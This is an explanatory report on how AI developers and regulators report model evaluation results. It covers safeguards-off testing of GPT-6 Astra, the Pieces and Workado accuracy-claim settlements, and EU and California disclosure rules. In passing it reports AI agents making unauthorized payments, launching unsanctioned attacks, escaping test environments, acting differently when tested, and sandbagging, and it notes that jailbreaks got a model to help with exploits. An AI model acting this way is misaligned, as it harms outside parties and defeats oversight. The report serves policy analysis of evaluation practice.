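Removing refusals does not always raise a score. On one of the harder biology tests, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 against 0.42 for the ordinary model, and on another it scored 0.35 against 0.40. Differences this small may be due to chance. OpenAI used the higher score each time, and all the scores were below its thresholds.

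Safeguards can also change how much better a new model looks than an old one. In simulated office work without instructions about when to ask for permission, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized payments or data leaks, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for its successor, Astra. With those instructions, which are included in the version users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the instructions and less than three times Astra's with them. OpenAI reported both comparisons in one table.

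Anthropic's reporting has also become more specific since the FAR.AI review. In its prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the company distinguishes tests with added safeguards from tests without them.

SecureBio, an outside organization, also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra with its cyber safeguards off. This access is close to what Bowen and colleagues had asked for.

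### GPT-6 Astra in different documents

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1, reporting the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to AISI, the best result earlier in the year on a smaller, weakly defended network was 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

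Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. But chance cannot explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test conditions matter more than the sample size. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns in both its article and the abstract of its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A regulator worried about theft has no reason to discount the result because the safeguards were off, since a thief with a stolen copy would not face OpenAI's safeguards either. The head start and the lack of a security team, however, weaken the result for all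 readers.

Headlines tend to omit test conditions such as whether safeguards were on. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) mentions in its summary that the safeguards were off, but its headline includes the time and not this condition. The five hours also refers to only the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9.

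The table below shows AISI's results alongside OpenAI's own from the system card. All of the results are public, so the last column lists the type of reader each one is most useful to.

| Test | Model version | Safeguards | Starting access | Metric | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber safeguards off | Head start from a setup error, no active defenders | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | Regulators |
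| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber safeguards off | Same | Succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs | Regulators |
| Attack on a real browser in a lab | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents | Broke the official release after 41 hours in total | Regulators |
| Fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra | Refusal training, no classifiers | Prompts only | Refused 91.5% | The public |
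| Demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Ordinary account | Completed 2.4% of tasks | Customers |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | Relaxed for vetted defenders | Approved account | Completed 92% of tasks | Customers |

The last two rows matter to a security company deciding whether to buy Astra. It would seem almost useless for this work with an ordinary account, but would do nearly all of it with OpenAI's approval under a program called Daybreak Blue.

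OpenAI's card also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in browser software, although OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of the flaws from training. When OpenAI used previously reported jailbreaks against the model with its safeguards on, none produced a successful exploit on that benchmark. This is only limited reassurance, because OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI says it has since taken measures against them.

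Most people will read OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which is much shorter than the full card. It says that Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability and can attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It gives no cyber scores and doesn't mention that Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on "hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. OpenAI included Irregular's findings in the full card, so in this case the shorter document makes the model look more dangerous than the detailed one does.

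The overview describes the model's own behavior more favorably than the card does. Both say that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is more likely to act as its developer intends, but only the card adds a sentence about limitations, including that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. OpenAI ran its own test of a similar temptation, also without cyber safeguards, and found that Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time. Both results may be right because the two tests used different scenarios, so matching the safeguards is not enough to make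 two results comparable.

### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Customers and most researchers also cannot repeat a safeguards-off test, because they can use only the protected model. They must trust the developer or an outside body with special access.

The problem extends to ordinary capability scores. Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing software or private grading methods, and others on very large amounts of computing or settings that Anthropic does not sell. When Simula published its summary, outsiders could not have tested the models because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export order.

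Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Users who do not know when the safeguard is active cannot tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or the safeguard, so a customer who gets a lower score than Anthropic did cannot easily find out why.

Simula found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the test questions. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. The researchers found similar limits on reproducibility in the OpenAI and Google cards, and safety setbacks comparable to Anthropic's in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. They concluded that the whole industry has a problem with transparency.

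### What a developer can reasonably keep secret

Developers have good reasons to tell governments more than the public. The public account of Astra's safeguards is a summary of an internal report, and OpenAI says the full version includes information that could help attackers. OpenAI also has not published the three biological attack scenarios it uses in testing, though it has shown them to selected outsiders. It did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because some users' copies might still have the flaws Astra exploited.

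Commercial secrecy is another reason, because several of Astra's biology tests use unpublished data from companies and academic scientists, who may not want competitors to see it. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that testing with safeguards off is also risky, because a developer may have to build a version of the model that never refuses, and somebody could steal it. They think strict limits on access can manage that risk.

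Developers can keep an attack secret and still disclose the test conditions, as OpenAI did with its browser test. The company withheld the product's name and the technique, but it disclosed the effort level of the model, Astra, the number of helper agents and the hours taken. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to break the official release. These details would give an attacker little help, but they let a reader judge the result. The danger of a test's content is therefore not a good enough reason to publish a score without the model version, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

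The settings themselves are sometimes sensitive. If a developer revealed that attacks began to work when it turned off a particular classifier, attackers would know which one to target. The developer could still publish the overall result, say that it had withheld the breakdown by setting, and give that breakdown to a government tester.

This works only if the government tester has enough time and access. Before Astra's release, AISI examined whether the model could evade monitoring. According to AISI's account in the system card, it had little time, could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, and on some long tasks was missing up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning.

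## Accuracy claims made to customers: Pieces Technologies and Workado

Government testers sometimes get special access to a model, but most customers rely on the seller's figures. If those figures mislead them, US consumer protection law offers some help. The Texas Attorney General used it in 2024 to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, did the same with Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text.

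### Fewer than one error in 100,000

Pieces, a company in Dallas, makes software that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Like other generative AI, the software can hallucinate, or state something false as though it were true. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised to hospitals a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, and hospitals cannot tell from the words "critical" and "severe" which errors count.

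The Texas Attorney General announced the settlement with Pieces in a press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. The press release is inconsistent about how much the state had established. In one paragraph the investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", but in another the metrics were only "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". The press release does not include the state's own estimate of the error rate.

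Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused the state of misrepresenting the agreement in the press release. No court decided who was right. The rate may have been false, or true under a definition that hospitals would not have expected.

The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company makes promises to the state without a trial. Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024) points out that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces said this was not a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

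The agreement's most useful term for customers requires Pieces to disclose how it defines and calculates any metric it advertises. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products.

### How a definition changes an error rate

An invented example shows why the definition matters. Suppose a program writes 1,000 patient summaries, each with 20 sentences and 400 words. Reviewers find 100 errors, each a single wrong word in a different summary. Ten of the errors could change a patient's treatment, and the doctor who checks the summaries misses one of the ten.

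| Errors counted (invented figures) | Per summary | Per sentence | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 errors | 10% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| The 10 that could change treatment | 1% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |
| The one that the doctor missed | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.00025% |

All nine rates are true, but the highest is 40,000 times the lowest, and only the lowest is below one in 100,000. The example shows that "less than one in 100,000" means little until the seller explains what it counted, though it is not evidence of how Pieces calculated its rate.

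The unit also changes the total number of errors implied by the rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. One per 100,000 words would mean about 21,600 if the summaries were as long as those in the example.

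Evidence for a rate per word is also much easier to gather than evidence for a rate per summary. If errors are independent, a company needs about 300,000 checks without a severe error to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in 100,000. Doctors would have to review about 300,000 summaries to support that rate per summary, but only about 750 summaries of 400 words to support it per word. Errors in real summaries probably cluster, which would raise the number needed for a rate per word. These figures also assume that reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only half, the measured rate will be half the true one.

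A duty to disclose the definition solves part of this problem. A hospital that knew the lowest rate in the table was per word could multiply it by 400 and get one missed severe error per 1,000 summaries. But it could not work out that the doctor had caught nine others unless the company also disclosed how many errors it had excluded at each step. The hospital would also struggle to compare Pieces with a competitor that had defined "severe" differently, since the settlement does not set a standard definition.

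### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

In the Workado case, the FTC had test results that contradicted the advertised accuracy. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold its AI Content Detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers. People could try it for free, and for about a year they could pay $49 a month for unlimited use. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes advertisements claiming 98% or 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and GPT-4. Workado also advertised that it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

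According to the FTC, Workado did no training of its own and used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The model's name included the word "academic", and the students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They had not used blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

The students tested their model on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published the results online. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic test and did no tests of its own on the marketing copy that its customers were likely to submit. The figure was probably a true score for the model on academic text, but hardly any of Workado's customers would use it for that.

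| Figure | What it measures | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | Share of academic texts classified correctly | Workado's advertisements |
| 74.5% | Share of non-academic texts classified correctly, in the students' best result | FTC complaint |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model caught | FTC complaint |

The FTC did not distinguish between the last two figures in public. When it announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and its consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". In its complaint, however, the FTC put accuracy on such content at 74.5%.

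The difference matters to anyone worried about a false accusation. If both figures came from the same test, and people had written half of the texts, the detector would have missed almost half of the AI text but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human text. A coin toss would flag half. The comparison with a coin toss is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will catch AI-written copy, but not as a description of the whole product. The FTC had attached a figure to the wrong metric, which was a milder version of Workado's mistake.

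The detector's accuracy also depends on how much of the text a customer checks was written by AI. On the same assumptions, it would be right about 92% of the time if AI wrote one text in ten, and about 57% of the time if AI wrote nine in ten. A seller could truthfully advertise either figure, so a buyer needs separate error rates for human and AI text.

### What the final order requires

The FTC made its order final in August 2025, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making any claim about how well its detectors work unless the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it each time it makes the claim.

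The evidence must also be sufficient in light of "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". This phrase is aimed at the kind of selection that the FTC had alleged, because Workado could no longer rely on the academic result and ignore the others. The company must keep:

- its reasons for choosing its metrics and test methods;
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses;
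- records of how it kept training data out of the test;
- its statistical analysis, including tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer;
- any evidence that contradicts its claims.

These are good records, but customers will not necessarily see them. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice about the proposed order, describes a requirement that the company post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this requirement but still refers to a provision on a "public statement". The FTC does not appear to have explained the change, and it told commenters on the proposal that it was issuing the order without modifications.

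Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked the FTC to require independent testing. The Center also wanted Workado to publish how effective its detectors are. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough and that a company's evidence could include independent tests. Workado did have to email its subscribers about the settlement.

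Texas required Pieces to explain its metrics to customers, while the FTC required Workado to hold good evidence for its accuracy claims and show it to the regulator on request. Customers would benefit from both requirements, because a clearly defined metric is of little use if the reported figure is wrong, and evidence in a company's files does not tell buyers which texts the company tested.

### When a claim is deceptive

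US law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A company can also deceive by leaving something out, even if everything it publishes is true.

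Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC alleged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. A company that makes a claim without such evidence can break the law even if the claim later turns out to be true.

The test fits the Workado case well. A reasonable marketer would assume that an advertised accuracy rate applied to marketing copy, and accuracy is the main reason to pay for a detector. A true figure can therefore be legally deceptive if it was measured in a different setting from the one customers would assume. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reached a similar conclusion about profit figures in its case against Trump Hotels.

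Llama 4 would be a harder case, with decent arguments on either side, because Meta had described the highly rated version as "experimental". A regulator would have to decide whether reasonable developers understood the warning, and whether a chat rating influenced their choice of a model they could download and try.

Regulators have to apply the test case by case because the result depends heavily on the wording, the audience and the product. Workado's order binds only Workado, and it does not specify how many texts another company should test or which metric it should use. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing. A settlement without an admission also leaves no court ruling for others to follow.

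Enforcement is also slow and comes after customers have seen the claim. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law, so somebody first has to notice a problem and investigate. Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 until about June 2024, and the order became final 14 months after they stopped. The order contains no fine, though each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

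This approach suits AI because products and tests change quickly. A regulator does not have to predict every misleading metric, and a general ban does not lock companies into a benchmark that soon becomes too easy. The threat of a case may also deter other companies from exaggerating, but deterrence is weaker when outsiders cannot check a score, because companies are then less likely to be caught.

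The law is weakest when a developer reports a true figure from an unusual test setting and nobody questions it. Workado's claim was easy to challenge because the students had published contradictory results. A developer of a leading model may be the only party with the full records of a test, and its customers may blame their own prompts when they get worse results. The developer may also have disclosed the setting deep in a system card, which would make a deception case harder even if few customers read it. No general rule of consumer law requires a company to publish every benchmark it ran. California bans misleading statements by large developers about catastrophic risk, but an ordinary accuracy score would rarely fall under that ban.

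### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC is now investigating much larger AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over potential risks to consumers. It opened the investigation in summer 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an organization that tests leading models for dangerous abilities.

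On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands the next day but declined to say more. An unnamed source quoted by the Axios reporter Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, said each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

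The FTC went further on October 26, when it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

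The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue, so an investigation is not a finding that a company broke the law. In these announcements, the FTC has not accused either company of misreporting a test result. The documents that Curi lists do not include evaluation results or metrics. The request for marketing materials could lead the FTC to examine advertised scores, but the reported focus is on safety incidents and harm to consumers.

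A separate lawsuit, also filed on October 14, is more relevant to what companies tell customers. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. These are also allegations. A general claim that a product is safe can mislead people even if it isn't based on a benchmark score.

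## What European law sends to regulators, customers and the public

The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance what a developer must write down about a model and who gets to read it, whereas US consumer protection law mostly applies after a company has made a misleading claim. Under the Act, the regulator gets the most detailed test results. Firms that build products on the model receive a shorter document that doesn't have to include scores, and the public may get only a summary.

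The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the main provision, requires developers to prepare:

- technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, for the European AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities, if they ask for it;
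- documentation for downstream providers, the firms that build their own AI systems on the model, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations;
- a public summary of the content used to train the model.

Developers of free, open-source models can skip the first two unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models, such as harm to public health or security. The Act uses "high-risk" for certain AI systems, which have separate rules.

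The Act is less clear about which developers must document evaluation results. Article 53 mentions these results for every general-purpose model, but the list of minimum contents, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, includes them only in the section on models with systemic risk. The list for downstream providers, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, omits them.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains the Act's requirements in more detail. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code or by other adequate means.

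### The Model Documentation Form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a *Model Documentation Form* for the basic documentation. Boxes beside each item show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
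| Number of parameters (the model's size) | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion | The same range |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as 3–6 months | Nothing |
| Types of source for the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
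| Hardware needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Evaluation results | No field | No field | No field |

For a model with 172 billion parameters, the AI Office could see "170 billion", while a national authority and a downstream provider would see "100–500 billion". These figures differ only in precision, so anyone who has the exact number can check the range. Evaluation scores are harder to check against each other, because nobody can calculate a model's score with safeguards on from its score with safeguards off.

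The form has no field for evaluation results because the Code covers them in the safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. The developer of a less advanced model could therefore complete the form without reporting any scores.

Downstream providers should receive their information without asking, but regulators have to request theirs, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what they strictly need.

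A downstream provider that wants test results can ask the developer for further information. The developer must supply what the provider needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, but can protect trade secrets. A firm building a desktop assistant, for example, would have a strong case for asking how often prompt injection succeeds when the model operates a computer. Only firms that build the model into an AI system have this right. A law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff would normally have to rely on its contract and on what the developer publishes.

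### What the Model Report must contain

For a model with systemic risk, a signatory must also write a Model Report for the AI Office. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, require it to include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks and scoring methods;
- how the testers elicited the model's abilities;
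- how the scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings and, where applicable, with human baselines;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that internal and external testers received;
- any available reports from the external testers.

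The requirement to report "all evaluation results" means a developer that ran a hacking test in ten settings could not send the AI Office only the most reassuring score. The random samples could also expose a faulty test, but five are too few to check a success rate. If an automated judge graded one answer in five wrongly, five samples would contain no grading mistakes about a third of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

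The main limit is that the results must be relevant to systemic risk, and the developer first judges which ones are. Meta's chat rating for Llama 4 would probably not have qualified. Much of what customers care about, such as how reliably a model processes invoices, may never reach the AI Office.

The Code's minimum standards for elicitation require testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and to match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools and scaffolding. Testers should also try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. But the Code does not set a number of attempts or a computing budget, so two developers could both follow it and produce scores that are hard to compare.

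Developers must also test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and the more their safety case depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. Testing teams should have suitable access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed or the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. If no outsider tested the model, the Model Report must justify this. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most risks.

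After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories set the criteria for selecting evaluators, but they normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The public could therefore see test results for that version that the developer did not choose to publish. Signatories do not have to provide this access if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

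### When the Model Report is due

The developer must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. It can remove from the report only what national security law requires it to remove.

A signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it promptly supplies an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The interim version must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but it need not include the full test results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

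The developer must update the report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing effort and a serious incident. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before the new version reaches the market. It must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

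Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for instance if a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Each update lists the changes.

These rules would catch a change that made a model more dangerous, but probably not one that only made it worse at everyday work, because such a change would not weaken the safety case. In July 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse in this way. After such a change, the developer would still have to keep the Model Documentation Form up to date, but the form does not include scores.

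### What the public gets

Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove details if publishing them would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

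The condition is better read broadly, because outside researchers and downstream firms also help to find risks, and the Code recognizes the value of working with them. But the wording leaves plenty of room for a developer to argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. The Code also sets no format or separate deadline for the summary, and it does not require the summary to include any scores or a note of what the developer has removed.

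A detailed system card could probably serve as the summary. A developer could also publish the whole Model Report, since the Code allows developers to send the AI Office a public link. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing the information in the Model Documentation Form.

### Following one result through the system

On OpenAI's test of exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% with an ordinary account and 92% with relaxed safeguards. Under the rules, both results would belong in the Model Report, because large-scale cyberattacks are one of four risks that every signatory must assess for these models.

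| Reader | What the rules provide | What the reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Model Report | Both rates, the safeguards behind each, the scoring and elicitation methods, and sample outputs |
| National authority | Nothing automatically, but it can ask through the AI Office | Whatever it strictly needs for its supervision |
| Firm building a security product on Astra | Model Documentation Form, plus a right to ask for more | Neither rate at first, but probably both on request |
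| Company that only subscribes to Astra | No right to either document | Whatever OpenAI publishes or agrees to in a contract |
| The public | A summary, if necessary | Perhaps that Astra is a capable hacker and has safeguards, without either rate |

OpenAI published both rates in its system card, so the public learned more than the Code guarantees.

### Whether the versions have to agree

The Code requires developers to compare scores across model versions and settings and explain the differences, but only within the Model Report, and the AI Office may be the only reader of that comparison. Nothing in Article 53, its two annexes or the Code's transparency and safety chapters requires a developer to reconcile the report with its public summary, customer documents or system card, or to tell the public if the AI Office received a different figure.

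Developers have some implied duty to keep the public summary consistent with the Model Report, because a document that contradicted the report would hardly be a summary of it. But a summary could give only Astra's 2.4% rate without contradicting a report that gave both rates. By contrast, from 2027 international accounting rules require companies to reconcile certain profit measures of their own with standard totals in their published accounts.

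The AI Office can compare the documents itself and ask about any difference. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The fine protects the regulator from false information more than it protects the public from a selective summary. The AI Office must also respect trade secrets under Article 78, so it cannot simply publish the missing scores. EU consumer law bans misleading advertising, but, as in the United States, an authority or court would have to consider each claim separately.

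### Who has signed and what the AI Office has done

In September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 organizations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Fewer of them owe Model Reports, because many do not make models with systemic risk.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright rules "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign at all, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list. These companies still have to meet any duties the Act places on their models, but they do not have to use the Code's forms and reports.

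Developers have longer, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This would include Llama 4 and o3 if they are still on the market.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering changes and imposing fines. In extreme cases, it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a Commission spokesman said in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may limit how many scores the office can check itself.

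Recent amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, left Article 53 unchanged. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. National authorities may therefore have less reason to request model documentation before then. Yicai also reports that the AI Office has opened a complaints channel for downstream providers, which could help a firm whose request for test results goes unanswered.

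The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received requests, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents, according to Constantin (2026),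 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by December 5 the AI Office was preparing formal cases against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The reported cases concern the agents' escape from their test environments, not any difference between the companies' public and confidential scores.

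## What US law makes public and what stays with government

The United States has no close equivalent of the Model Report that developers give to the European AI Office. The closest requirements are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law relies mainly on documents that companies publish, and the state receives little confidential information under it. The federal government also evaluates new models, under a framework that it has kept almost entirely secret.

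### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing falls outside the law, however capable it is. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2027, a state department must advise each year on whether these definitions need updating.

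Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers. The developer sets its own thresholds, which don't have to be numbers.

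When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer's report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The law does not mention metrics, baselines or evaluation settings. A company could therefore write that its model stayed below the danger threshold in hacking tests, without giving the score, the number of attempts or the safeguards in place, and argue that it had summarized the result. Customers get even less information, because the law addresses catastrophic risk rather than a model's everyday reliability.

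| Document | Who receives it | When | Are scores required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed at least yearly | No |
| Transparency report | The public | By the model's release | Only a summary of results |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Critical safety incident report | The same office | Normally within 15 days | No |

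### What stays with the state or the company

The internal-use summaries cover risks from models that a developer runs inside the company, where it may have switched off the safeguards. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so the confidential summary may be the only account of an unreleased model that anyone outside the company receives.

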